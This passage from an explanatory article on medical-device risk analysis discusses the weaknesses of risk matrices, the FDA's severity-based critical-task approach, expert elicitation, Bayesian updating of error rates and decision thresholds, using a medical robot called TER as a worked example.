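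The people who choose the levels can make the compression worse. *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases* (Smith et al., 2009) found that, in matrices from industry, likelihood ratings tended to cluster near the middle and severity ratings were systematically raised. If most hazards end up in a few cells, the matrix does little to distinguish them.

A widely proposed remedy is to use logarithmic scales on both axes. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argues that they distinguish better between hazards of very different sizes. They also make the matrix easier to colour, because hazards with the same product of likelihood and severity lie on a straight diagonal, and a designer can give each diagonal of cells its own rating.

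Suppose every level on both axes covers a factor of ten. Each diagonal of cells then covers a factor of 100 in risk and overlaps with the next diagonal by a factor of ten. The matrix can rank two hazards on neighbouring diagonals in the wrong order, but only if their risks differ by less than a factor of ten. If hazards lie evenly within the cells on a logarithmic scale, about 1 in 24 pairs on neighbouring diagonals is ranked wrongly. Hazards two or more diagonals apart are always in the right order. This guarantee no longer holds if either scale has unequal steps, as the military likelihood scale does.

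In 2015 Duijm went further and suggested replacing the cells with a diagram that has continuous probability and consequence scales. Two hazards just either side of a cell boundary would then appear close together. A diagram can also show uncertainty, and *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (2016) reviews ways of drawing it. The error probability for TER's air pressure, 0.0023 to 0.23, would be a long bar instead of a point.

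In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) found another source of reversals while designing weather warnings. In their example, a 10% chance of moderate rain triggers a yellow warning. A forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse triggers the warning. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain triggers no warning, even though its total chance of at least moderate rain is 27%.

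Taggart and Wilke solve this by defining the severity levels as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster rates the likelihood of each and issues the highest warning that results. Safety analysts could do the same for a needlestick by rating the chance of "serious harm or worse" instead of the chance of serious harm alone. Taggart and Wilke also give formulas for scoring the forecasts against what happened. Forecasters can use these because they see the weather every day, but the developers of a new medical device may wait years for enough outcomes.

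### How people read a matrix

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public in total. They modelled the displays on the National Risk Register, the UK government's account of the threats facing the country. The register has five likelihood levels, each covering chances about five times as high as those in the level below. Participants answered 18 questions comparing flood risks, such as which of two risks a local government had reduced more.

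In the first experiment, people who saw an ordinary matrix answered 7.6 questions correctly on average, and people who read a short paragraph instead answered 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner did significantly better than those who read the paragraph, but they averaged only 7.75.

In the second experiment, some participants saw the levels labelled 1 to 5, and others saw them labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the previous one. Average scores were 7.6 with the first set of labels and 10.4 with the second. Most of the benefit remained after the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading a ratio off the labels.

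The labels helped far more than the grid did. A paragraph with the multiplying labels and a separate key scored 10.9, almost as high as the best matrix (11.05). However, each display contained only one or two risks, and a grid might be more useful for comparing fifty. Sutherland and colleagues also acknowledge that numbers such as 625 could make a rough assessment look precise. Such labels would be misleading on a severity scale with undefined steps.

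Colour can affect decisions too. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Which risk should I fix?* that people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that people who were good with numbers were the most likely to do so. On the military matrix, cutting the probability of a critical injury from 0.0011 to 0.0009 lowers the rating from serious to medium. Cutting it from 0.009 to 0.0011 prevents about 40 times as many injuries but leaves the rating at serious.

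Sutherland and Protopopescu therefore advise against using colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. *Color and Risk Evaluation*, which quotes the published study, describes a possible exception for matrices that show when an organisation must act. The Department of Defense's matrix is one of these, because its rating determines who may accept a risk. But this gives a programme manager who wants to avoid a senior official's review another reason to choose the smaller improvement.

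### What to compare a matrix with

Cox judges the matrix against the true probability and consequence of each hazard. Analysts rarely know either for human error, so defenders can fairly reply that this standard is unattainable. Talbot, a risk consultant, accepts most of the critics' findings but objects that studying a poorly defined matrix without the information people put into it does not represent real use. Glen Alleman, a reader of the Eight to Late post, describes more careful use in his crewed spaceflight programme. The programme defined the five levels on each axis in specific engineering terms for each class of risk, and a board gathered the data before placing a risk in the matrix.

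Defenders also value the process of filling in a matrix. Talbot (2018) argues that it prompts discussion, sometimes more useful than the rating itself, keeps a workshop on track and directs attention to the highest risks. Vatanpour and colleagues take a similar view and recommend using the ratings only to inform decisions. A team that writes down why it chose each level also leaves a record that later reviewers can challenge, although a list or a failure table could include the same reasons.

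Critics answer that the discussion may be about the wrong thing. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when practitioners at a conference called matrices good communication tools, Bratvold replied that using them means "having the wrong conversation". Wolters Kluwer advises people to consider possible accident scenarios and the controls that would stop them instead of pondering whether a probability is a 3 or a 4. The TER analysts found the gap in their knowledge of the maximum air pressure this way, by tracing the effects of an error.

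Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, addresses the claim that matrices are the only option when numbers are "scarce or nonexistent". An expert who chooses a likelihood level is still estimating a probability, with the same biases, and adds uncertainty about what the level means. Wall would rather use experts to help build a quantitative model, but the example given is earthquake damage, for which geologists can supply the average number of earthquakes a year. The developers of a new device have no comparable record of human errors.

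A realistic comparison is therefore between a matrix and an inaccurate numerical estimate. Suppose that estimates scatter around the true error rates in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that 72% fall within a factor of ten, as in Kirwan's test, and that the inaccuracies are independent. If one human error is ten times as likely as another, the estimates will put the two in the right order about 78% of the time, rising to about 94% for a hundredfold difference. Estimates by the same analyst may all be too high or all too low, which would make the order more reliable.

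With such estimates, about 22% of pairs that differ tenfold would be in the wrong order before anyone used a matrix. A logarithmic matrix with perfect inputs would reverse only about 4% of pairs on neighbouring diagonals, which also typically differ by a factor of ten. Poor estimates would therefore cause much more misranking than a well-designed grid. This conclusion applies to logarithmic matrices with equal steps, but not to the military matrix, which can reverse much larger differences. Analysts need not discard their estimates, since they can write the numbers beside the ratings.

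The other realistic alternative is unaided judgement, but there is little evidence on whether matrices improve on it. Cox found little research on whether matrices improve decisions, and Thomas and colleagues later found no published studies showing that they do. The closest thing to a control is the paragraph that Sutherland and colleagues tested in their experiments, but it gave readers the same likelihood and impact levels as the matrix. A fairer test would give two groups of analysts the same hazards, ask only one group to use a matrix, and compare their priorities with what later went wrong. *A comparative overview of aggregation methods of a graphical risk assessment* notes that researchers have not evaluated many of the proposed replacements for matrices in detail or have tried them only in case studies.

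People are still finding new uses for risk matrices. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) lists their flaws as lack of detail, inaccurate calculations and biases, but then uses a modified matrix to rank unsafe actions in the operation of electric air taxis. *Managing psychosocial hazards in the workplace* recommends matrices for hazards to workers' mental well-being, partly because the usual cut-off values often relate to only one harm, such as depression.

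Cox's analysis best supports using a risk matrix for screening, because a weakly consistent matrix reliably separates the highest-rated hazards from the lowest-rated ones. A team can act on the top group, set the bottom group aside and examine the rest more closely. The team still needs to rate the likelihood of the harm, not just of the error, and check that no low-rated hazards are close to a boundary.

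Coarse ratings can help when the inputs are very uncertain. For excess air pressure on TER, the estimated error probability ranges from 0.0023 to 0.23. If one such error in 1,000 killed a patient, the probability of death would be between about 2 in a million and 2 in 10,000. That whole range is "remote" on the military scale, so the risk is serious throughout. If one error in 100 were fatal, the range would extend into "occasional", and the risk could be serious or high. The team would then need a better estimate of the error probability to settle the rating.

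## Judging use errors by severity alone

A team that rates excess air pressure on TER in a risk matrix needs at least a rough idea of how often the error will happen. But the FDA advises medical device manufacturers to choose which use errors to work on by the severity of the possible harm, without rating how likely the errors are.

### Why the FDA sets probability aside

In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the FDA considers severity "more meaningful" than probability for deciding whether to design out a use error or reduce the harm it causes. The FDA's reasons are that probability is "very difficult to determine for use errors" and that many use errors are discovered only when people try out the device.

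The difficulty of estimating probability is the better of the two reasons for judging use errors by severity alone. The other reason, that some errors are unforeseen, is weaker because analysts cannot rate the severity of an error they have not thought of. Unforeseen errors are mainly a reason to watch people use the device, which the FDA also recommends.

Manufacturers apply the policy by identifying critical tasks, which are tasks that would or could cause serious harm to the patient or user if done wrongly or left out. Harm includes compromised medical care, so a delayed diagnosis can count even if the device injures nobody. A task can be critical no matter how rarely people get it wrong. Some critical tasks rarely come up in normal use, and the FDA wants manufacturers to include these in the final test of the design when the risk is severe enough to warrant it.

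Research Collective reports that the August 2026 revision does not change this reasoning, and Emergo by UL lists the focus on critical tasks among the expectations that stayed the same.

### The use-related risk analysis table

In May 2026, the FDA issued separate guidance on the human factors information that manufacturers should submit when they apply to sell a device. It includes a format for a use-related risk analysis, a table that covers users' tasks in much the same way as a failure table covers components. Two members of the agency's human factors team, Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, describe its columns:

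| Column | What the manufacturer enters |
|---|---|
| Task number | A label for the task |
| User task | A specific task involving the device |
| Possible use error | A wrong action, or a failure to act, that the manufacturer predicts |
| Hazardous situation | The circumstances in which the error exposes someone or something to a hazard |
| Potential harm | The specific harm to the patient or operator, such as sepsis or asphyxiation |
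| Severity of harm | A level, usually from the manufacturer's own scale |
| Critical task | Yes or no |
| Risk control measures | Design features such as interlocks, and labels or instructions |
| Validation method | How the manufacturer will check that the measures work, such as simulated use or questions that test users' knowledge |

The table has no column for the likelihood of the error or for the likelihood that the error leads to harm. This fits poorly with the stated purpose of the analysis. In the 2022 draft of the guidance, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, FDA defined use-related risk as a combination that includes probability and severity, and said that the analysis should estimate this risk. A manufacturer who fills in only the table's columns estimates severity but not probability. However, the guidance does not replace the manufacturer's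 general risk management, so estimates of probability may appear in other records.

The severity level determines the yes-or-no entry, so the manufacturer must decide which levels count as serious harm. The 2022 draft defined serious harm as death or serious injury. An injury was serious if it threatened life, caused permanent damage that was more than trivial, or needed treatment to prevent permanent damage. This boundary does not match every severity scale. A cut that needs a few stitches is "serious" on ISO's example scale because it requires medical treatment, but it would not meet the FDA's definition if it would have left only a small scar without stitches. The FDA therefore asked manufacturers to describe their severity levels and cite any standard they took them from.

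### From a critical task to a validation test

The entry for critical tasks helps determine how much evidence the manufacturer submits. In the 2026 guidance, the FDA sets out four questions:

1. Is the device a modification of an existing one? If not, the manufacturer goes straight to question 3.
2. Has the modification changed the user interface, the intended users or uses, the place of use, the training or the labelling? If not, a short summary is enough (category 1).
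3. Does a new device have any critical tasks, or does a modification add or affect any? If not, the manufacturer submits a written rationale for leaving out test data (category 2).
4. Given the history of the user interface, its complexity and the existing risk controls, should the manufacturer submit validation test data? If not, a written rationale is again enough (category 2). If so, the manufacturer submits a full report with the test results (category 3).

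Under the 2022 draft, a "yes" to question 3 led directly to category 3. The FDA added question 4 in the final version, so a critical task no longer automatically requires the manufacturer to submit test data.

Fiala and Maiorana give the example of a new single-use blood lancet with a self-retracting blade. Using it involves critical tasks, but it is simple and resembles lancets sold for many years, so the manufacturer can explain why it is not submitting a test. The manufacturer would need to submit a test for an implanted drug pump whose controller changes from a monochrome screen to a colour touchscreen, because the change affects critical tasks, the interface is complex, and there is a history of use errors.

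A device's history is partly evidence of how likely errors are. If people have used similar lancets for years with few reported injuries, serious errors are probably uncommon, although complaint records rarely include the number of uses. So although the FDA leaves likelihood out when it defines a critical task, it considers indirect evidence of likelihood when deciding whether it needs to see a test.

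In the transcript of a public briefing, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff say that question 4 involves the most discretion. They decline to define a complex interface, because complexity depends on the users and the setting as well as the device. They also say that the categories affect only what a manufacturer submits, so a device in category 1 has to meet the same standard of testing as a similar device in category 3.

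Specialists differ on how much testing will result from the FDA's final guidance. *Decision Point D and Other Changes*, from humanfactors.ca, describes greater flexibility because manufacturers have a new way to justify submitting no test. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions*, expects that more devices may need a test because the FDA's electronic application form now raises human factors in every review. Both could be right, since humanfactors.ca compares the final guidance with the 2022 draft and Lenz compares it with earlier practice. Lenz adds that reviewers usually expect to see the results of any study, so a company that leaves them out should be ready to supply them.

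### A lower threshold for drugs combined with devices

In its 2024 draft guidance for products such as prefilled syringes and autoinjectors, the FDA sets a lower threshold and treats a task as critical if an error could cause any harm, serious or not.

The draft includes two rows from a table for an imaginary autoinjector. In one, the patient doesn't pull off the cap at first. This delays the injection, but the drug is not urgent and the delay has no significant clinical effect, so removing the cap is not a critical task. In the other, the patient holds the button down for less than the required ten seconds and gets too little of the drug. Even one such error may weaken symptom control, so holding the button down is a critical task. It might not be critical under the definition for ordinary devices, because weaker symptom control isn't always a serious harm.

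A product with more critical tasks does not always need more tests. In one of the draft's examples, a company develops a prefilled syringe for nurses, who often perform the same tasks with similar products, and the FDA agrees that the company need not submit a test. In another, untrained people must use an autoinjector in a noisy, stressful emergency, and the FDA agrees that the company should submit one. Errors are less likely among experienced nurses than among untrained people in an emergency, so likelihood again affects the decision even though it does not appear in the table.

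### The three TER errors in the table

The table below applies the FDA's columns to the three errors in setting TER's air pressure. The severity levels and the pressure regulators come from the 2004 analysis. The screen prompt, the lock and the tests are illustrative examples.

| Column | Omits the step | Sets the pressure before switching on the power supply | Sets the pressure too high |
|---|---|---|---|
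| Hazardous situation | Patient waits with a limp robot on the abdomen | Robot moves while the operator is close to it | Robot moves uncontrollably against the patient |
| Potential harm | Stress, or a late diagnosis in an emergency | Injury to the operator | Injury to the patient |
| Severity | 4, minor | 2, severe | 1, catastrophic |
| Critical task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk control | Screen prompt | Lock that keeps the valve shut until the power is on | Gauge and pressure regulators |
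| Validation method | Simulated set-up | Simulated set-up and a test of the lock | Simulated set-up and a test of the regulators |
| 2004 likelihood (not in the FDA's table) | Probable | Probable | Occasional |

The omission gets a "yes" despite its minor severity because the FDA classifies tasks, not individual errors. All three errors belong to the task of setting the air pressure, and two of them could cause serious harm. The omission might also get a "yes" on its own if TER were used in emergencies, since a late diagnosis counts as compromised medical care.

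In 2004, the team rated setting the pressure too early as more likely but less severe than setting it too high, so which error was worst depended on how the team weighed likelihood against severity. Ranking by severity alone puts setting the pressure too high first. This ignores the team's judgement that an early setting was more likely, but the team had no data to support that judgement.

As a new device with a critical task, TER would go on to question 4. It had almost no history of use, and setting it up involved many steps and connections, which the FDA treats as signs of a complex interface, so the team would probably have to submit a validation test. The 2004 table led to design proposals, but it did not link each error to a test with users.

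### Assuming that the error happens

Analysts can also avoid estimating an error rate by assuming that the error will happen. Manufacturers do this for software failures under IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software. They assume a program will fail, then decide how strictly to develop it based on the harm that could follow.

For a human error, this means setting the probability of the error to 1 and keeping the probability of harm given the error. The FDA's table leaves out both probabilities. Keeping the probability of harm given the error can be useful when equipment can stop the error from causing harm. Suppose TER's pressure regulator fails to stop excess pressure 1 time in 10,000. Even if the assistant set the pressure too high at every examination, excess pressure would reach the muscles in only 1 examination in 10,000, or about once in 172 years at 58 examinations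 a year.

The team could calculate this limit without knowing how often assistants make the error. They would need the regulator's failure rate, which engineers can measure by testing many identical regulators. The tests would have to include repeated excess pressure, since that may wear the regulators out. The method gives no useful limit when nothing can prevent the error from causing harm. For example, if the assistant forgets to set the pressure in an emergency and nobody notices, nothing prevents the delay.

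The US military standard MIL-STD-882E describes the probability of software failure as difficult to determine, so it uses a related method for software. Analysts replace likelihood with five control categories, based on how much control the software has and what could intervene if it fails. They combine the category with the severity of the mishap to get an index from 1 to 5, where 1 calls for the most thorough analysis and testing.

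| Control category | Role of the software | Index for a catastrophic mishap |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene safely | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, but leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or displays information that requires immediate action | 1 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with independent backups | 2 |
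| Influential | Provides safety information for decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 |
| No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and provides no safety information | 5 |

The categories are for software, but analysts could classify a person's actions similarly. On TER without regulators, the pressure the assistant sets goes straight to the muscles, and only someone who reads the gauge can correct it. Regulators add an independent safeguard, which would change the category but not the 2004 likelihood and severity ratings. However, a category indicates only that a safeguard exists, so a regulator that fails once in ten times would be in the same category as one that fails once in 10,000.

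The standard table in Guiochet's HAZOP–UML method for robots also has no likelihood column. Its twelve columns include the guide word, the deviation, its effect in the real world, its possible causes and safety recommendations. The analyst rates the severity of the worst-case effect. One row for the walking aid MIRAS covers the condition that the robot must be in front of the patient before the patient stands up. Using the guide word "no", the analyst considers a patient who tries to stand when the robot is somewhere else, and who may fall.

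Analysts can still find remedies this way. For MIRAS, they made safety recommendations for 157 of the 297 meaningful deviations in the use cases and messages. One was for the robot to send a regular signal to the staff's control panel, which would raise an alarm if the signal stopped. Using the method, they also found every hazard that a safety analyst and robot experts had identified in an earlier workshop, along with some new ones. The analysis took less than half a month of one person's work for each of three robots.

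### The costs of leaving out likelihood

If severity alone decides which tasks are critical, a device can have many critical tasks. For the company that rated nearly every error with its lumbar puncture device catastrophic, nearly every task would be critical. The FDA expects the validation test to include every critical task, and accepts that some devices have so many that the manufacturer may need more than one session. A long list can also draw attention away from the tasks that most need it.

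Severity cannot rank errors that have the same severity level. In an extract from the MIRAS hazard list, four of the five hazards are "severe", including a fall caused by the robot and a robot that keeps moving after it should have switched to a safe mode. The full list of 16 may be more varied, but a team that could fix only one of these four would need another way to choose. Counting the deviations that lead to each hazard would not solve this, because the count reflects how many ways the hazard can arise, not how often it does.

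Equally severe errors can differ greatly in how much harm they cause overall. Suppose three errors would be equally harmful and equally likely to cause harm once made, but people make them once in 100, once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 uses. Over 10,000 uses, a manufacturer should expect about 100 errors of the first kind, 10 of the second and 1 of the third. If the remedies cost the same and work equally well, fixing the first error would prevent 100 times as much harm as fixing the third. The choice of which error to fix first matters less when remedies are cheap, since the manufacturer can then fix all three.

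A manufacturer also cannot use severity alone to show that the remaining risk is small. Locks, alarms and clearer labels usually make harm less likely but not less severe, so the severity rating may stay the same after the manufacturer adds them.

The FDA accepts that no device can be free of risk. If serious use errors persist in the validation test, the manufacturer has to show that it cannot practicably make them less likely and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Both arguments depend on probability. A modest medical benefit might outweigh an injury that occurs in 1 use out of a million, but not an equally severe injury that occurs in 1 use out of 100.

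### Whether to bring probability back

Zampa argues that specialists should consider probability again, because being hard to measure does not make it unimportant. His objection that small tests miss rare errors applies here too, because observers cannot investigate the cause of an error that nobody makes during the test.

Specialists had reasons for moving away from probability. Zampa recounts that some companies used to declare a device safe if, for example, 95% of users completed a task, and regulators asked about the other 5%. Manufacturers must now look for the cause of every error seen on a critical task, even if only one participant makes it. Zampa accepts this and would fix such errors where possible, but he is concerned about the serious errors that no participant makes.

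Strochlic and Wiklund, whom Zampa quotes, defend relying on severity because a wildly wrong estimate of likelihood can do harm. A team that estimates the likelihood of an error at 1 in 10,000, when people actually make it once in 100 uses, might decide not to fix it. Strochlic and Wiklund would therefore base the decision to reduce a risk on severity, whether the likelihood is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. An international technical report on usability, IEC/TR 62366-2, also advises manufacturers to focus mainly on severity.

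Zampa is right about testing, but adding a likelihood column would not solve the problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects 1 user in 200, a manufacturer would need about 600 participants, whatever likelihood it had written in the table. From a probability estimate, the team could at least see that a test with 15 people had little chance of revealing the error. It could then add a lock or a limit to the design instead of relying on an error-free test.

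The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Strochlic and Wiklund accept that probability may be useful in a final estimate of the remaining risk, which is the use Zampa wants to develop. For TER, severity alone would justify fitting the pressure regulators. To decide whether the robot was then safe enough to use, the team would still need to estimate how often a patient might be hurt.

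## Ranges and expert estimates in place of words

The TER team had no error rates, but it could have given a range instead of a word such as "occasional". An analyst can state the lowest and highest plausible values and carry both through the calculation.

### Multiplying two ranges

A range is most useful if readers know what the probability refers to, how sure the analyst is that the true value lies inside it, and why. For example, an analyst might write "0.001 to 0.01 per examination, 90% sure, from watching 20 set-ups of a similar robot".

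The table applies this to two of TER's errors, using invented ranges.

| | Pressure set before the power is on | Pressure set too high |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the error | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0001 to 0.003 |
| Probability of injury, given the error | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Probability of injury per examination | 0.00001 to 0.003 | 0.00001 to 0.0015 |

The last row gives the product of the two low ends and the product of the two high ends. At 58 examinations a year, the high ends mean an injury about every 6 years from setting the pressure too early and every 11 or 12 years from setting it too high. The low ends mean one injury about every 1,700 years for each error.

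The two results overlap almost completely, so the team could not tell which error would injure people more often. Both errors would be rated "high" on the US military matrix using the team's 2004 ratings. That shared rating could mean that the risks are similar or that nobody knows which is greater, and only the ranges show that it is uncertain which is greater.

The team can also use the ranges to decide what to study next. For the early setting, the probability of injury is more uncertain than the error rate, so the team would learn most by testing how the robot moves when air arrives too soon. For excess pressure, the error rate is more uncertain, so the team would learn more from a bench trial with nurses.

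Multiplying the ends of the ranges can exaggerate the uncertainty, because two unrelated factors are unlikely to both be at their extremes. Suppose each input is a 90% range, the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the factors are independent. The 90% ranges for injury then shrink to about 0.00002 to 0.0014 for the early setting and 0.00002 to 0.0008 for excess pressure. The probability that the early setting causes injury more often is only 58%. The wider ranges from multiplying the ends are safer if one condition, such as poor light, affects both factors.

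### How analysts question experts

If nobody has measured the inputs, analysts can ask people who know the task. Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for turning their knowledge into probabilities. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) describes its use in a large American study of reactor risk. After criticism of earlier practice, the analysts chose experts with diverse opinions, trained them to recognise biases and documented the results in full.

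Jain (2004), in *Status Report for the ACRS Joint Subcommittees*, a briefing for the US nuclear regulator's safety advisers, reproduces a procedure that Forester and colleagues developed for ATHEANA, one of the methods tested at Halden. It works as follows:

1. A facilitator describes the accident to a group of trainers, operations staff and risk analysts. They discuss what would help or hinder a crew, and check a list of about 50 factors for anything they have missed.
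2. Each expert works alone and starts with the worst case, such as the weakest crew on shift in the middle of the night. The answer is the 99th percentile, a value that the expert is 99% sure the true probability does not exceed.
3. The expert estimates the best case, the 1st percentile, and then five values in between. One is the median, which the true probability is equally likely to fall above or below.
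4. Everyone explains their evidence to the group. The facilitator draws the curves, questions the differences and leads the group towards one agreed curve.

The experts start with the extremes to limit anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first value one considers. In experiments, people did this even when they knew the starting value was random. To make small probabilities easier to picture, the facilitator asks how many crews out of 10, 100 or 1,000 would fail. Experts may think in words first, with "unlikely" standing for about 0.01, but they must answer in numbers.

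Forester and colleagues tried the procedure in risk analyses of three plants, and the experts found it easy to agree. But a group can agree because one member dominates it. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) does not require consensus. It calls for three workshops, in which experts examine the data, defend their individual judgements and review the combined result. The aim is to represent the spread of views among specialists, so the final report must keep widely different judgements visible.

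Analysts can also combine estimates with a formula. Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984), in *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, used the geometric mean, which for five estimates is the fifth root of their product. In their sample calculation, estimates of 0.001, 0.01, 0.003, 0.0004 and 0.005 have a geometric mean of 0.0023. The ordinary average is 0.0039, because the largest estimate has more influence on it. Choosing the formula also takes judgement. If only the expert who said 0.01 had seen the error happen, the geometric mean would give that expert's estimate too little weight.

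### How accurate the experts are

Comer and colleagues asked 19 reactor instructors about 35 tasks, choosing instructors because they had watched many operators deal with simulated accidents. The instructors estimated each error probability directly. They also compared tasks in pairs, picking the more likely error, and the researchers used a few tasks with existing estimates to convert these choices into probabilities.

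The instructors were consistent with one another, although they had little confidence in their own judgements. For tasks involving whole plant systems, the two techniques differed by a factor of ten on only one task. They agreed partly because the researchers used the instructors' direct estimates to convert the paired choices into estimates. The researchers had no recorded error rates for comparison, so the study does not show whether the instructors' estimates were accurate.

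Researchers can test the accuracy of expert estimates in fields where the outcomes become known. Seaver and Stillwell (1983), in *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities*, reviewed such tests. Weather forecasters did best, with stated probabilities that closely matched how often the events happened. Doctors and nurses also did well, but tended to overestimate the likelihood of severe outcomes. Bankers and stock analysts did no better than random guessing. The weather forecasters' skill did not carry over to other subjects.

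Seaver and Stillwell also warn that many ways of asking for probabilities work poorly when the probabilities are very small. A nurse might therefore judge fairly well how often colleagues would forget to set TER's air pressure, but overestimate the probability of an error that could kill a patient. The same nurse might not distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000.

Experts' ranges are often too narrow. Forester and colleagues cite research in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, but about half of the ranges missed it. If judgements follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a range from 0.001 to 0.01 with that miss rate would have to span a factor of about 2,800, instead of 10, to contain the true value 98% of the time. Most people in these studies were neither specialists in the subject nor practised in giving probabilities, so trained experts may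 do better.

Experience can cause overconfidence. Someone who has never seen an error in 20 years may conclude that it cannot happen. By the same arithmetic as for error-free trials, 20 years without an error are still compatible with a rate of one every seven years. The facilitator should ask for the evidence behind each judgement, so that the group notices when the evidence is this weak.

### Updating an estimate after a trial

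Bayesian updating combines an earlier estimate, called the prior, with new observations. The curve from an expert elicitation can serve as the prior. In August 2005, the NRC held a workshop on using such methods with recorded data to improve human error probabilities.

For an error probability, a convenient prior is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which has this mean:

mean = a / (a + b)

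After a trial, the analyst updates a Beta(a, b) distribution for the error probability by adding the number of errors to a and the number of error-free attempts to b. Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 0.01, which the TER team could have taken from THERP as the probability of forgetting a step. It carries about as much weight as 100 earlier attempts with one error. Beta(0.1, 9.9) has the same mean but a tenth of the weight.

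| Trial result | Mean, starting from Beta(1, 99) | Mean, starting from Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| No trial yet | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| No errors in 15 attempts | 0.0087 | 0.004 |
| 1 error in 15 | 0.017 | 0.044 |
| 5 errors in 15 | 0.052 | 0.20 |
| No errors in 300 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| 1 error in 300 | 0.005 | 0.0035 |

With the Beta(1, 99) prior, 15 attempts without an error lower the estimate by only 13%, because the prior already implied an 87% chance of that result. One error in the 15 attempts would almost double the estimate. A manufacturer whose test of 15 people produced no errors therefore still relies mostly on what it believed beforehand. It would take 300 error-free attempts to cut the estimate to a quarter of its original value.

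The two priors give different estimates after the same trial, so an analyst who reports only "0.01" leaves out important information about which prior was used. After 300 attempts without an error, the estimates still differ by a factor of eight, but with one error in 300 they are within a factor of 1.5.

A confident prior can also hide a serious problem. If 5 of 15 nurses set the pressure wrongly, the Beta(1, 99) prior leads to an estimate of 0.052, although a third of the nurses made the error. Under that prior, the chance of five or more errors was about 1 in 50,000, so the team should doubt the prior and investigate the valve instead of reporting 5%.

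### Whether a better estimate would change the decision

A better estimate is worth getting only if it could change the team's decision. To check, the team can calculate the probability at which its decision would change and see whether that value lies inside the range.

Suppose that a remedy would prevent every injury from setting TER's pressure too early. The robot will perform 58 examinations a year for ten years, or 580 in total, and each injury costs $100,000 in treatment and compensation. The remedy pays for itself if the probability of injury per examination is above this value:

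break-even probability = cost of remedy / (580 × $100,000)

The table compares three invented costs with the range of 0.00001 to 0.003.

| Cost of remedy | Break-even probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.000009 | Fit the remedy, because the whole range is higher |
| $20,000 | 0.00034 | Depends on where in the range the true value lies |
| $200,000 | 0.0034 | Not worth its cost on these figures, because the whole range is lower |

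A better estimate could change the decision only for the $20,000 remedy. The costliest mistake would be to leave out that remedy when the true probability is 0.003, which would save $20,000 but lead to an expected $174,000 in injuries. The team should therefore spend no more than the difference, $154,000, on a study. Most studies would be worth much less because they might not change the decision.

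A hospital that does not want to put a price on injuries can compare each error's range with the highest probability of injury it would accept. If that limit is one injury in a million examinations, both of TER's errors need a remedy, because both ranges lie entirely above it.

The draft guidance that Jain reproduces similarly allows a deliberately pessimistic estimate where that is enough for the decision, and warns that more realism could waste resources. It also cautions that such an estimate can hide weaknesses in how a plant operates. In its 2024 guidance, the NRC tells analysts to try out the combined expert estimate in the intended decision before finalising it. This shows whether the experts' disagreements would affect the outcome.

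Adhikari and colleagues distinguish between estimating a system's overall failure probability, for instance to license it, and looking for ways to improve its design. A rough ranking of errors can be enough for design work, where they argue human reliability analysis probably has its greatest effect.

### Precision and rounding

Some analysts prefer words because a figure such as 0.0087 suggests more knowledge than they have. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether precision adds anything in international politics, another field with few reliable rates. They used 888,328 forecasts from 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date.

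The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category and compared its accuracy before and after rounding. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. The table shows how much rounding worsened the average score. The top forecasters were the best 2% in each year of the tournament.

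| Categories | All forecasters | Top forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as US intelligence agencies define them | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three | 12% | 236% |
| Two | 31% | 562% |

The top forecasters' percentages are large partly because their scores were good to begin with and partly because a few questions raised the averages. Their median losses with equal categories were 10%, 55% and 142%. Forecasters with an hour of training in probability could make finer distinctions than others, while education and numerical ability made little difference.

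These percentages do not transfer directly to human error. The lowest of the seven equal categories runs from 0% to 14%, which includes nearly all human error probabilities. Within that category, rounding worsened the top forecasters' scores by 86% on average. For all forecasters together, it worsened the average score by 3.4% but slightly improved the median. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped especially with very rare events, but these results suggest that the benefit depends on the forecaster's skill. Mellers, another of the researchers, accepts that worries about false precision "can be real", but says that using too few categories still makes political forecasts less accurate.

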